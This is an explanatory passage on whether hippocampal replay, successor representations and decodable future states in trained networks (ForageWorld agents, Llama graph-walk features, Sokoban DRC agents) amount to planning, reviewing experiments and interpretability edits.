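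The proposal would explain why Duvelle and colleagues found no effect in CA1. It also predicts that locking a door in their maze should change fields in the subiculum. Bennett and colleagues had data only from animals exploring freely, and they leave open how the subiculum responds when an animal has to change its policy. If they are right about the 20 seconds, a decoder might identify the corner a rat is heading for well before it arrives, even though the rat is only following its habit of hugging the walls.

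### Replays that go round new barriers

Place fields are only one way the hippocampus could represent routes. Duvelle and colleagues suggested that replay might contain the information about the doors instead. In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, Widloski and Foster (2022) recorded place fields and replay at the same time.

The rats searched for chocolate milk in a square arena, 90 centimetres wide, with nine small wells in the floor. On every other trial, the milk came from the same well, called Home. On the trials in between, it came from one of the other eight, chosen at random and marked by a light. The rats learned to go to Home without a cue. Before each session, the experimenters chose a new Home and placed six barriers in twelve possible slots, which allows 924 layouts. The barriers were rows of thin transparent rods that the rats could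 see and smell through, so a new layout greatly changed the available routes but barely affected the view. Some of the rats had more than 90 sessions.

The researchers recorded 156 place cells at a time on average, and as many as 295. Three of the four rats had enough cells for an analysis of replay.

Widloski and Foster measured how well replays fitted the barriers by dividing each replay into short steps. A step scored high if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and low if it ran towards it. They left out steps very close to a barrier, where their data were less reliable. They then calculated how the same replays would have scored under each of the other 923 layouts. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the replays fitted the actual layout better than at least 95 percent of the others. Chance would produce one or two such sessions. The fit appeared early in a session and extended about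 18 centimetres from the barriers.

A second analysis included the many bursts of activity that were too short or patchy to count as replays. For every pair of places, the researchers measured the typical delay between the first appearing in the activity and the second. The delay was longer if a barrier lay between the two places. Most of the activity during pauses seems to have been sensitive to the layout, not just the small share of events that traced a clear path.

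The replays were also related to the rats' goals. When a rat was drinking away from Home, its replays ended at Home more often than at other wells, and the rat was more likely to go Home after such a replay. Replays followed the path the rat was about to take more closely than the one it had just taken.

The place fields changed much less. Widloski and Foster compared each cell's field across neighbouring sessions and counted it as stable in 58 percent of 2,887 comparisons. The pattern of activity across all the cells at a given location was stable in 87 percent of cases. Decoding the replays with fields from a neighbouring session, when the barriers had been elsewhere, gave largely the same paths.

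Replays can change while place fields stay the same, because a place field is the area where a cell fires and a replay is a sequence of cells firing. In a predictive map, however, a cell's field also depends on the available routes to the place it represents. If a barrier cuts off one well from another, the cell for the second well should fire less at the first. The replays in this experiment adapted to the new routes while most of the fields stayed where they were, so information about the layout must be somewhere other than in those fields. Widloski and Foster suggest that it is in the strength of the connections between place cells, or in other brain regions that influence replay.

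The unstable cells complicate this conclusion. Their fields changed mostly near barriers that had moved, and returned when the experimenters put a barrier back. Widloski and Foster take this to mean that the cells respond to the barriers themselves, but an SR would behave the same way, and would also explain why these fields took a while to settle in each session. The evidence against an SR as the source of the flexible replays is that the replays adapted early, and that the delays across barriers remained when the researchers used only the stable cells.

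A few of the rats' replays went straight through a barrier. In a simulated network whose connections mixed an old layout with the new one, most replays also went round the new barrier and a few went through it. The rats' replays may therefore have crossed the barrier because connections from the old layout hadn't faded yet. Such replays would be expected if activity simply spreads from cell to cell, but a rat searching an imperfect map would produce them too.

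### Is flexible replay search?

Replays that go round a new barrier and end at the current goal look far more like planning than a place field does. They clearly show responsiveness, one of the four marks of a plan, but there is less evidence for the other three. Widloski and Foster did not show that the rats replayed competing routes and then picked one. Replays that end at Home are linked to later visits to Home, and the replay may have influenced the choice, but a strong memory of Home could equally have produced both.

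A replay of a route the animal has never walked also isn't enough to show planning, because joining familiar steps together doesn't require comparing where they lead. An SR that learns only through eligibility traces could pass a transition test only with such replays, and rats produce them. In an experiment by Anoopum Gupta and colleagues, which Diekmann and colleagues describe, rats ran laps in one direction, and some of their replays traced shortcuts that the experimenters had prevented them from taking.

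Whether replay is search depends on what it does for the animal. In the account closest to search, the animal uses replay to try out a route. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a recurrent network to find a goal in small mazes whose walls and goal changed every 20 seconds. At each step the network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of the available time, or run a rollout, which took 120 milliseconds. In a rollout it simulated up to eight moves, using its own policy to choose them and a learned world model to predict where they led. It then received the simulated moves as input, along with whether they had reached the goal.

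In training, the network learned when a rollout was worth the time and ended up using one at about 30 percent of its steps. Its weights were fixed after training, so a rollout could affect its next moves only by changing its hidden activity. The network was more likely to use rollouts in situations where 94 people playing the same game took longer to think.

A rollout alone only samples what the agent would probably do, so it contains no more of a plan than an SR does. It becomes part of a search because its result affects what the agent chooses. Jensen and colleagues predict that a replay makes the animal more likely to follow the replayed path if it reaches the goal, and less likely if it ends badly. A decoder that labelled every replay as the animal's intended route would be wrong about the replays that end badly. Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from rats in a similar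 maze and found that the replays resembled the network's rollouts.

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed another influential account in 2018, in which replay corrects stored values (explained in Antonov and Dayan's *Exploring replay*, 2025). Each replayed step updates the value of one action, as in Sutton's Dyna, but Mattar and Daw calculated which update would help most. An update's priority is the product of its Gain and its Need. Gain is how much the update would improve the animal's choice at the replayed place. Need is the SR's entry for that place, starting from the animal's current location.

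For example, suppose the rat in the two-step maze is at S, with food worth 10 in A1 and 6 in B1. It has just learned that A2 has food worth 12 and B2 has food worth 20, but it hasn't yet updated the values of the doors. In A, the doors to A1 and A2 are worth 9 and 10.8. With its old habit of taking A2 only one time in ten, the rat would get 9.18 on average. An update that made it always take A2 would raise this to 10.8, a Gain of 1.62. In B, the doors to B1 and B2 are worth 5.4 and 18, the old habit yields 6.66, and the Gain is 11.34.

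The rat goes to A far more often than to B, so Need is 0.81 for A and 0.09 for B. The priorities are 1.62 × 0.81 = 1.31 for A and 11.34 × 0.09 = 1.02 for B. The rat should replay the step from A to A2 first, even though it has more to gain in B. Once it has also updated the door in B, the turn from S into B becomes worth replaying, because its value has risen to 16.2. The corrections move backwards from the food, which would produce a reverse replay.

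As with SR-Dyna, if the rat makes updates while resting after a meal, it doesn't need to search when it is next at S. If it makes them at S, just before turning, they serve much the same purpose as a search. In both cases, the account predicts replay where a correction would soon improve a choice, and little replay of a well-practised route in a maze that hasn't changed.

Mattar and Daw assumed an animal that knows its environment completely, and Antonov and Dayan extend their theory to animals that don't. In their example, an animal knows that one option pays off 51 percent of the time and estimates 50 percent for another, but has hardly any evidence for that estimate. The original theory gives priority to the known option, while the extended theory gives it to the uncertain one, because trying it might reveal that it is better. By the same logic, a rat that isn't sure whether a door is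 still locked may replay a route through it to decide whether the door is worth checking, without expecting to get through.

Diekmann and colleagues doubt that a brain could calculate Gain. It would have to try out an update for every stored memory, record how much each one helped, and undo them all before making the best one. In their alternative, replay spreads through what the animal has learned without any calculation of benefit. After one remembered step, the priority of every other step is

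strength × similarity × (1 − inhibition)

A step's strength grows with how often the animal has experienced it and how often it was rewarded. Similarity depends on how close the two steps are in the default representation, which takes walls into account. Inhibition stops the replay from returning to where it has just been. The model then picks the next step at random, with higher-priority steps more likely to be chosen.

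This was enough to reproduce Widloski and Foster's main result. Across three successive layouts, the simulated replays never crossed a barrier, whereas replays guided by straight-line distance did. But Diekmann and colleagues gave the model the barrier positions whenever the layout changed. Their simulations show how replay can avoid barriers when the animal already knows the layout, but not how a rat learns a new layout within minutes.

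Replays in this model can be useful without being plans. An agent that learned action values from them did nearly as well in three mazes as one that used Mattar and Daw's priorities. In another simulation, the agent received a shock at the dark end of a track, where it had previously spent most of its time. Its replays kept running into the dark end because its memories of being there were strong, and the agent learned from these replays to stay away. In experiments, rats have also replayed paths into a place where they had received a shock. Someone who decoded such a path as a plan would wrongly predict that the animal was about to go there.

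In another account, replay prepares memories that later guide the animal's behavior. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (Bakermans, Warren and colleagues, 2025) starts from cells that signal the distance and direction to an object, a wall or a reward. When a rat finds food, replay can run from the food to distant parts of the maze and store, at each place, the distance and direction back to the food, for example three steps north. The next time the rat is at that place, it recalls the direction and goes north. It doesn't need to compare routes, because it already knows how to act on a direction.

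Unlike the others, this account predicts that when replay stores a new memory at a distant place, a new place field should appear there. Bakermans and colleagues found such fields in two sets of recordings, after replays that started from newly discovered landmarks. When a landmark moved, a new field formed at the same distance and direction from its new position. These findings are compatible with Widloski and Foster's results, since most fields can stay stable while a minority change.

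| Account | What a replay does | Which paths it favours | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Tries out a possible route | Routes the animal might take next | Immediate, towards good routes and away from bad ones |
| Value updates | Corrects the stored value of an action | Places where a correction would soon improve a choice | Lasting, wherever values have changed |
| Spreading | Follows learned connections | Familiar and rewarded places | Only through what the animal learns from the replay |
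| Memory building | Stores the direction to a goal or wall at distant places | Paths from newly found goals and landmarks | At the next visit to those places |

Replays that conform to barriers aren't evidence for any one of these accounts over the others, because each can produce them if the animal's map contains the current layout. The timing of replays and the paths they cover are more informative. In a study of people by Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, replay of possible future paths was stronger before a choice when planning was more useful, as one would expect of rollouts. After people had learned the outcome, they tended to replay paths they had visited less in the recent past. Neither rollouts nor a process that favours frequent experiences explains this, but replaying those paths would help to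 keep old memories from fading.

Replay during rest can also matter for later decisions. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that replay in people's brains at rest was related to their ability to change their plans afterwards, and suggests that surprising outcomes determine what they replay. This fits the idea that replay updates stored values. Replay probably has more than one purpose, so a path decoded just before a choice is more likely to be search than the same path decoded after a meal.

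## Predictive features in trained networks

Researchers can trace the source of a decodable future state more easily in an artificial network than in a brain, because they choose the training objective, can record every unit, and can train the network again with part of the objective removed. They need these advantages because training can make an agent's future states decodable in several ways that involve no search.

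### Sources of decodable futures

The most direct way to get predictive features in a network is to train it to output a successor representation (SR) or successor features. The network then contains a forecast because its engineers trained it to produce one, so decoding future states from it only confirms that the training worked.

An auxiliary loss can have a similar effect. This is an extra training objective that shapes the network's activity, although the agent doesn't need the extra output in order to act. Lawson and colleagues, for example, train an agent to imitate recorded trajectories and add a loss for predicting the network's own representation of a state k steps later. They draw k at random, with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹. The probabilities of the possible target states are then

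(1 − γ)(P + γP² + γ²P³ + …)

which is the SR without the present visit, multiplied by a constant. In the two-step maze with γ = 0.9, the target for S is room A with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and room A1 with probability 0.09 × 0.81 = 0.0729. Both numbers are one ninth of the SR's entries for those rooms. With γ = 0, k is always 1 and the network learns only about the next step.

Lawson and colleagues wanted agents to complete routes that nobody had demonstrated. Suppose the recordings contain trips from S to a crossing W, and trips from elsewhere through W to F, but none from S to F. Because W often leads to F, the auxiliary loss gives W and F similar representations. An agent at S with the goal F will tend to set off as if its goal were W, and from W it can imitate the recorded trips to F. On the OGBench suite of goal-reaching tasks, this method did better on average than the other auxiliary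 losses they tried. Predicting only the next step helped less. The agent never compares the new route with another, even though the route looks like the result of planning.

Language models are trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and this can also produce predictive features. Each prediction covers only one token, but the model's processing at later positions in the text uses its activity at earlier ones. Training can therefore favour storing information several words before it becomes useful.

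Value learning is a less reliable source of predictive features. Carvalho and colleagues count stored action values as predictive representations because they are stored answers to a question about the future. States with the same future have the same value, so training a network to estimate values somewhat encourages it to represent those states alike. But this training does little to make the network separate states whose futures are different but equally good, such as rooms A and B when A1 and B1 contain the same amount of food.

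Finally, the network may contain no forecast at all. If the agent moves in a regular way, its present position can be enough to work out where it will be. Suppose an agent walks round a circle at constant speed, and its network stores only its coordinates x and y, measured from the centre. Fifty steps later it has moved round by an angle θ, so its new coordinates are

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

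For any fixed delay, θ is constant, so this is a linear function of x and y. A linear decoder can learn it and predict the agent's position 50 or 5,000 steps ahead without error. How far ahead decoding works depends here on how regular the agent's movement is, and the agent represents nothing beyond the present.

### ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler and colleagues can decode their foraging agents' future states, and they interpret this as a sign of planning. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid where an agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators. It sees only the 9-by-11 window of squares around it. It earns rewards by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. Patches of food run out as the agent eats and refill slowly, so it has to leave them and come back later. In every episode, the agent starts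 at the centre of a new arena.

The agent was a recurrent network with 512 units, trained by model-free reinforcement learning for 3 billion steps. An auxiliary loss also trained it to output its current position relative to the start, but not its future positions.

For each delay, they trained a separate linear decoder to turn the 512 activities into two coordinates. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to make the decoder less likely to fit noise. They trained on the first 75 percent of each episode and tested on the last 25 percent. A random split would have put neighbouring moments, with almost identical activity, in both the training and test sets. The score was the typical distance between the estimated and true positions, and the chance baseline was the agent's average displacement per time step.

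The decoders beat this baseline up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. The same decoder worked in many arenas, so it wasn't just fitted to one layout. The agents ate about once every 95 steps, so the decoders reached roughly as far as the next meal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concluded that the agents could plan over long horizons. In an April 2026 post about the project, they called the result "a strong indicator of planning".

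### Present position and regular movement

The decoders may have needed little more than the agent's current position. The agents slept on about 26 percent of steps and couldn't move while asleep, so they often stayed close to where they were. They also sometimes returned to the start, which made their movement more predictable.

To see how much this can help, suppose that an agent's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start along one axis is 20 squares, and that its positions 50 steps apart have a correlation of 0.7. These numbers are invented, but they show what a decoder can do without a destination:

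- Guessing that the agent will be at the start gives a typical error of 20 squares.
- Guessing that it will stay where it is gives 20 × √(2 × 0.3) = 15.5 squares.
- Multiplying its present coordinate by 0.7 gives 20 × √(1 − 0.49) = 14.3 squares.

The last guess is best because an agent far from the start tends to come back, and a linear decoder that has found the present position will learn to make that guess. "Average displacement" could refer to something like one of the first two guesses, but either way the decoder beats the baseline without information about where the agent intends to go. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no comparison with a decoder given only the true present position, which would have shown how much the rest of the activity contributed.

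This explanation also fits their finding that decoding worked about as far into the past as into the future. An agent's present position gives information about both where it has been and where it will go, whereas a plan concerns only the future, so an explanation based on planning would need a separate memory with a similar range.

In the other result, decoding stayed at chance when locations were expressed relative to the agent instead of the start. An agent's future position relative to the start is its present position plus its movement in between. If a decoder can recover the sum but not the movement, most of its success probably comes from the present position. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the coordinates relative to the agent also depended on which way the agent faced, which can make them harder for a linear decoder to recover.

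A third result suggests that the activity contained more than the agent's present position. The decoders for past and future positions relied on overlapping sets of units, but the overlap shrank at longer delays. Decoders that used only the present position would rely on the same units. The extra information could be a destination or the agent's heading, which shifts the best guesses about future and past positions in opposite directions.

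### Training without the position loss

When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without the auxiliary loss, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance, but the agents' movement patterns hardly changed. This is the strongest reason to doubt the planning interpretation, although these agents performed worse in large arenas, but not in small ones.

The two groups of agents moved in much the same way, but only one had decodable future states. If decodability measured planning, an objective about the agent's present position would have produced long-range planning that barely affected its movement. A simpler explanation is that the loss made the present position easy for a linear decoder to read, and the agents moved regularly enough for their present position to predict their future states.

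Pruning about 90 percent of the network's weights during training improved the decoding of positions but left the agents' rewards about the same.

The agents without the auxiliary loss still learned values with γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, but this was not enough to make their future positions linearly decodable.

These results don't rule out planning. An agent trained without the loss may represent its destination in a form that a linear decoder can't read, such as a walking direction that depends on what it can see. The loss may also have helped agents to plan. An agent that knows where it is can make better use of what it remembers about distant food, and this should matter most in large arenas, where the loss improved performance.

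Simmons-Edler and colleagues also didn't edit the decoded activity to see whether the agent would change course. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports such edits for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### How the agents chose where to eat

The behavioural evidence from ForageWorld is more interesting than the decoding. In each new arena, the agents began with widening loops that started and ended near the centre. Once they had covered much of the arena, they travelled more directly between food patches they had already found. The reward did not specifically encourage exploration. Agents without a recurrent memory often got stuck in small loops and survived for much less time.

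The researchers also fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices by five agents to find out which earlier experiences made an agent return to one patch instead of another. They treated the moment 50 steps before each meal as the time of the choice. The agents preferred patches where they had been recently and had seen many cows, and they tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. They also slightly preferred patches where they had estimated their own position less accurately.

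These agents therefore remember several places and what happened there, and these memories influence where they go. This is more than a fixed habit, and it is some evidence of two of the marks of a plan, alternatives and responsiveness.

It is weaker evidence that the agents select a destination in advance and then head for it. The model had no term for distance, and recently visited patches are often nearby, so some of the preference for recent patches may be a preference for close ones. The time of the choice is also an assumption. Fifty steps before a meal, an agent may have been wandering in a promising direction and seen a cow only later.

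Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge in their post that behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent is planning. An agent on its way to food could be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment from memory, or following a simple rule. They favoured planning because of the decoding result.

### Features in Llama that resemble an SR

Finding an SR in a network that was not trained to output one would reveal something about what networks learn by themselves, but many other representations can look like an SR, so the claim needs good evidence. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find one in the open-weight model Llama 3 70B, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*.

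The model was given a long list of words to continue. The words came from a random walk on a hidden graph with three communities of five nodes, like the one in Schapiro and colleagues' experiment with images. Each node had four neighbours, and two nodes in each community linked it to other communities. The task involved no rewards or decisions. Each of the 20 runs had 401 observations and used new random words for the nodes, so the model could learn the graph only from the list.

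Because the walk moved to one of four neighbours at random, even a perfect predictor would get the next word right 25 percent of the time. Llama averaged 24.3 percent and came close to that maximum after about 100 steps.

To look for an SR, Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs a layer's activity from features, only a few of which are active at a time. They also simulated two simple learners on the same walks. One learned an SR by TD learning, and the other counted steps to estimate the transition matrix P. For every node, they found the Llama feature that correlated best with each learner's estimates, and averaged the results.

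| Quantity in the simulated learner | Highest average correlation with Llama's features |
|---|---|
| SR | 0.62 |
| Transition matrix | 0.49 |
| TD error for the SR | 0.60 |
| Surprise at each step, given the transition matrix | 0.18 |

A linear decoder could also identify which nodes linked two communities, although predicting the next word didn't require this information. Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, two other language models, gave similar results.

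Demircan and colleagues then switched off the feature in layer 64 that best matched the TD error. Llama's accuracy dropped from 24.3 to 18.9 percent, its later features correlated less with the SR, and the pattern of communities in the next layer became distorted. The feature clearly matters for the task, but it is less certain that it matters because it works as a TD error. In the experiments with rewards, switching off features that had little correlation with TD errors made little difference, but the researchers describe no such control for the graph task.

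This graph also makes it hard to tell prediction from memory. Its links work in both directions, so a random walk on it looks the same forwards and backwards. The expected discounted number of past visits to each node therefore equals the expected discounted number of future visits. A fading record of recent words would on average match the SR as well as a forecast would, and a language model can easily build such a record because the whole list is in its prompt. Graphs with one-way links would separate the two explanations, just as running in one direction along a track reveals the backward skew of place fields.

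### Copying word pairs or learning the graph

Researchers have since disagreed about whether language models learn the structure of such graphs at all. Much of the debate concerns an experiment in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park et al., 2025), which gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks on graphs of unrelated words, including a 4-by-4 grid. As the walk grew longer, the model's activity for words adjacent on the graph became more similar, until a two-dimensional plot of the activity looked like the grid. The model's predictions improved rapidly soon afterwards, and Park and colleagues concluded that reorganising its representations had enabled the model to do the task.

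*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the text, an induction circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. On a random walk, every word the circuit recalls this way is a valid next step, so the model can do well without representing the grid as a whole.

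The circuit consists of two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it. Induction heads use this information to find which words followed earlier occurrences of the current word. The full model assigned about 90 percent of its predicted probability to valid next words. This fell to about 40 percent when Arditi disabled the 32 strongest induction heads, and to about 30 percent when he disabled the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Disabling 32 random heads lowered it only to about 85 percent.

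The grid-like pattern survived without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that these heads mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. He tested this idea by giving each of the 16 words a random list of numbers e and adding the average of its neighbours' lists:

ẽ = e + Pe = (I + P)e

One round of mixing was enough to make a plot of the words look like the grid. The sum that defines the SR begins with I + γP, so this model contains the first two terms of an SR with γ set to 1. But it obtained them from the previous word, without predicting anything, which shows that a record of the past can look like a predictive map.

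Previous-token heads are active from the start of the list, but the grid becomes visible only after many words. Arditi acknowledges that mixing alone doesn't explain this delay. He studied a smaller Llama model on a different graph, so his results don't directly refute those of Demircan and colleagues. They had themselves asked whether induction heads could produce the features they found.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the change in geometry, but the models had difficulty using the new representations, which is another reason for caution. In one test, an instruction separated the walk from the question, so several tokens passed before the model had to apply what it had learned.

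Other results are harder to explain by copying alone. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the walk took place on a hidden 4-by-4 grid, and each node produced one of four words at random. The model still gave higher scores to words from neighbouring nodes than to others. This design makes copying harder but doesn't exclude it. The grid has 24 links, each of which the walk can cross in two directions, with 16 possible word pairs per direction, or 768 pairs. A list of 2,048 words would contain all but about 7 percent of them. The difference in scores also appeared in a zero-shot condition, which is stronger evidence against copying alone because a circuit that only recalls earlier pairs would have trouble producing it.

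Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tested whether the graph information affects the model's predictions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B one walk on a grid and another on a ring, both ending in the same word. When they copied the late-layer activity at that word from the grid run into the ring run, the model's preference switched almost completely to the word's neighbours on the grid. From layer 26 of 32 onwards, the switch included neighbours that had never followed the word in the ring run.

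They take this as evidence that the model does more than repeat pairs it has seen. But those pairs could have appeared in the grid run, where an induction circuit could already have found the answer. Copying activity from such a late layer may just transfer a finished prediction.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering experiment avoids this problem. They calculated the average difference between the model's activity on grids and on rings, and added a multiple of it to new ring runs. This moved the model's preference about 45 percent of the way to the grid, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. So a general signal for the type of graph seems to influence the predictions. But steering had much less effect on neighbours that the model hadn't seen together, which suggests that the model still relies heavily on remembered pairs. They conclude that the model uses copying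 and a representation of the graph in parallel.

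## Results in trained networks that point to plans

The best evidence for a plan inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a small warehouse. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues went further than the ForageWorld researchers. They decoded the agent's future, watched the decoded future change while the agent stood still, and then edited it to see whether the agent would act differently.

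### The puzzle and the decoded map

Their version of Sokoban has an 8-by-8 board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level can no longer be solved unless that corner is a target. The agent loses 0.01 points for every step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

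The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Information mostly spreads from a square to its neighbours. Bush and colleagues trained the agent on 900,000 levels by model-free reinforcement learning. It then solved 97.3 percent of levels it had never seen.

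For each square, they decoded the direction in which the agent would next move onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". Suppose a box is two squares to the left of its target and the agent is going to push it straight there. The push label is then "right" for the box's square and the square between it and the target, and "never" for squares off the box's route.

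The decoders were linear and took as input only the 32 numbers for the square being classified. With 160 weights each, they could not have computed a route themselves. Because most squares have the label "never", the researchers scored the decoders by macro F1, which weights all five labels equally and is 1 for a perfect decoder.

| What the decoder estimates | From the network's activity | From the contents of the square |
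|---|---|---|
| Agent's next move onto the square | 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the layer | 0.23 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 0.87 to 0.93, depending on the layer | 0.25 |

The baseline in the last column is easy to beat because it uses only what is on one square, such as a wall or a box. Adding the eight surrounding squares raises it to 0.46 for the agent and 0.52 for boxes, while decoding from the network's activity reaches about 0.89 and 0.94. These scores show that the network has computed information about future movements, since a small decoder limited to one square could not have found a route across the board. That information may be no more than an onlooker could work out, because a person who could see the whole board would do much better than either baseline.

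Bush and colleagues had much less success decoding the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten. Although these decoders used the activity of a whole layer and had 10,240 weights, they only slightly outperformed a baseline that took the board as input. A linear decoder can predict which squares the agent will visit, but it can barely predict when the agent will visit them.

This makes the decoded map look a lot like a row of the SR, which also lists future visits without their order. Successor features can also contain the same arrows as the decoded map if they include features such as "pushes a box off this square to the right". We therefore can't tell from the map's format whether the network has a plan or a forecast.

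A map stored in the weights can't explain the result, because the test levels were new. Even on a board without walls, there are about 400 billion ways to place four boxes and four targets. But the Sokoban network could have learned a general habit, such as pushing each box towards the nearest target, and could forecast where this habit leads on each new board it sees. SR-MB does something similar when it recalculates where the rat's habits will lead, without considering other habits.

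### Routes that change before the agent moves

A forecast of this kind should show where the agent's habits lead, and need not include routes that the agent considers and rejects. Yet the decoded maps seem to include such routes. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the map showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two boxes started with routes to the same target, and the network then changed one route to lead elsewhere.

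Early errors in a forecast could look the same, so Bush and colleagues also added a wall across a decoded route after the agent's first step. In all five levels they show, the map changed over the next few steps to a route around the wall. When they instead removed walls to open shorter routes, the map changed in only three of five levels. They suggest that the network may stop searching once a route connects a box to a target. If so, the network behaves a bit like a person who sticks to a plan that still works. An agent that recalculated a forecast from scratch at every step should respond to an opened route as readily as to a blocked one. Ten handmade levels are too few to settle this, though.

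The network still produced routes from boxes to targets when the researchers removed the agent from the board, though in some of these levels the routes later faded. With no agent to push the boxes, a correct forecast would show no box movement on any square. The result is therefore some evidence that the network computes routes for boxes and doesn't just predict its own behaviour. But the network had never encountered a board without an agent, so it may have applied a learned forecast where it no longer made sense.

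The decoded maps also predicted the agent's later behavior better when it had to wait five steps before its first move, which gave the network 15 extra ticks to run. Waiting helped the agent solve more levels, too. During the first fifth of training, this benefit appeared at about the same time as maps that could be decoded well.

A benefit from extra computation is ambiguous because calculating a forecast takes time too, but it is more informative in one set of levels. In these levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed more waiting steps when the corridor was longer, with none for length 2, two for length 10, and three for length 14. In the decoded maps, a route grew backwards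 from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first move changed once the route reached the entrance.

### Editing the map

To test whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the decoder's direction for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate movement at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

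| Layer edited | Agent's route, decoder's directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, decoder's directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, presumably because disturbing the activity along the short route can stop the agent from taking it. Their success varied widely from one direction to another, but the decoder's directions did much better at every layer.

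The edits are better evidence for a plan than causal influence alone would be. Strengthening a predicted visit in a successor representation (SR) makes a rat more or less likely to go there, depending on what it expects to find. In these levels, the long route takes more steps than the short one and offers nothing extra. The agent still took it after the researchers wrote it into the map, as one would expect if the map controls where the agent goes.

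The "never" part of the edit is harder to interpret. If the network treats "never" as a sign that a square is impassable, a planner and a forecaster would both avoid that square. Without this part, the edits worked less well, especially for the agent's route, where the drop was much larger than for the box's. The evidence for a plan is therefore stronger for box routes.

Another edit shows a later step affecting an earlier one. Bush and colleagues made 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent must not block, and the agent failed all of them unless it had time to wait. They then edited the network's activity to represent the agent stepping into the mouth of the corridor. At the second layer, this edit was highly successful in getting the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. Since the edit didn't specify what to do with the box, the network seems to have inferred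 that the box could not go where the agent would need to walk.

### How the network builds and chooses a route

Decoded maps can suggest that a network compares routes, but they don't show how. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the process in the weights of another Sokoban network with the same design. They could read the routes without a decoder. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them represent routes. One channel, for example, is active at the squares from which a box will move right.

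The connections between these channels shift activity by one square in the direction of movement. They are part of a world model that the network learned even though its training was model-free. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases its last few steps, so a different route can develop.

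When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within about two steps only one was. When they deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

A predictive-feature account does not easily explain this result. If an agent took each route half of the time, its successor representation (SR) would contain both at half strength, and nothing in the SR calculation would select one. A forecast could contain a single route if another part of the network had already chosen it, but here the choice happens in the map itself. The network therefore shows alternatives and selection as well as responsiveness.

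The network selects routes in a fairly crude way. It tends to select the route that first connects a box to a target, which is usually the shorter one, but its activity does not represent how long a route is. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

The agent also relies on routes it has already worked out. Erasing what the route channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The difference isn't just because there are more route channels, since erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3 percent. This supports the view that the stored routes control later actions, because a network that worked out each move from scratch would lose little from the erasure.

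Even in this network, decoders were an imperfect guide to what the agent uses, because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement made it take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for edits along the decoder's directions. For box movements the difference was small, at 86.3 and 82.5 percent. Decoding may also be the easier part of such research. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* reports that AI agents given the trained Sokoban network and the research question recovered about three quarters of Bush and colleagues' findings. These AI agents did best on decoding but missed the finding that the network searches from both ends.

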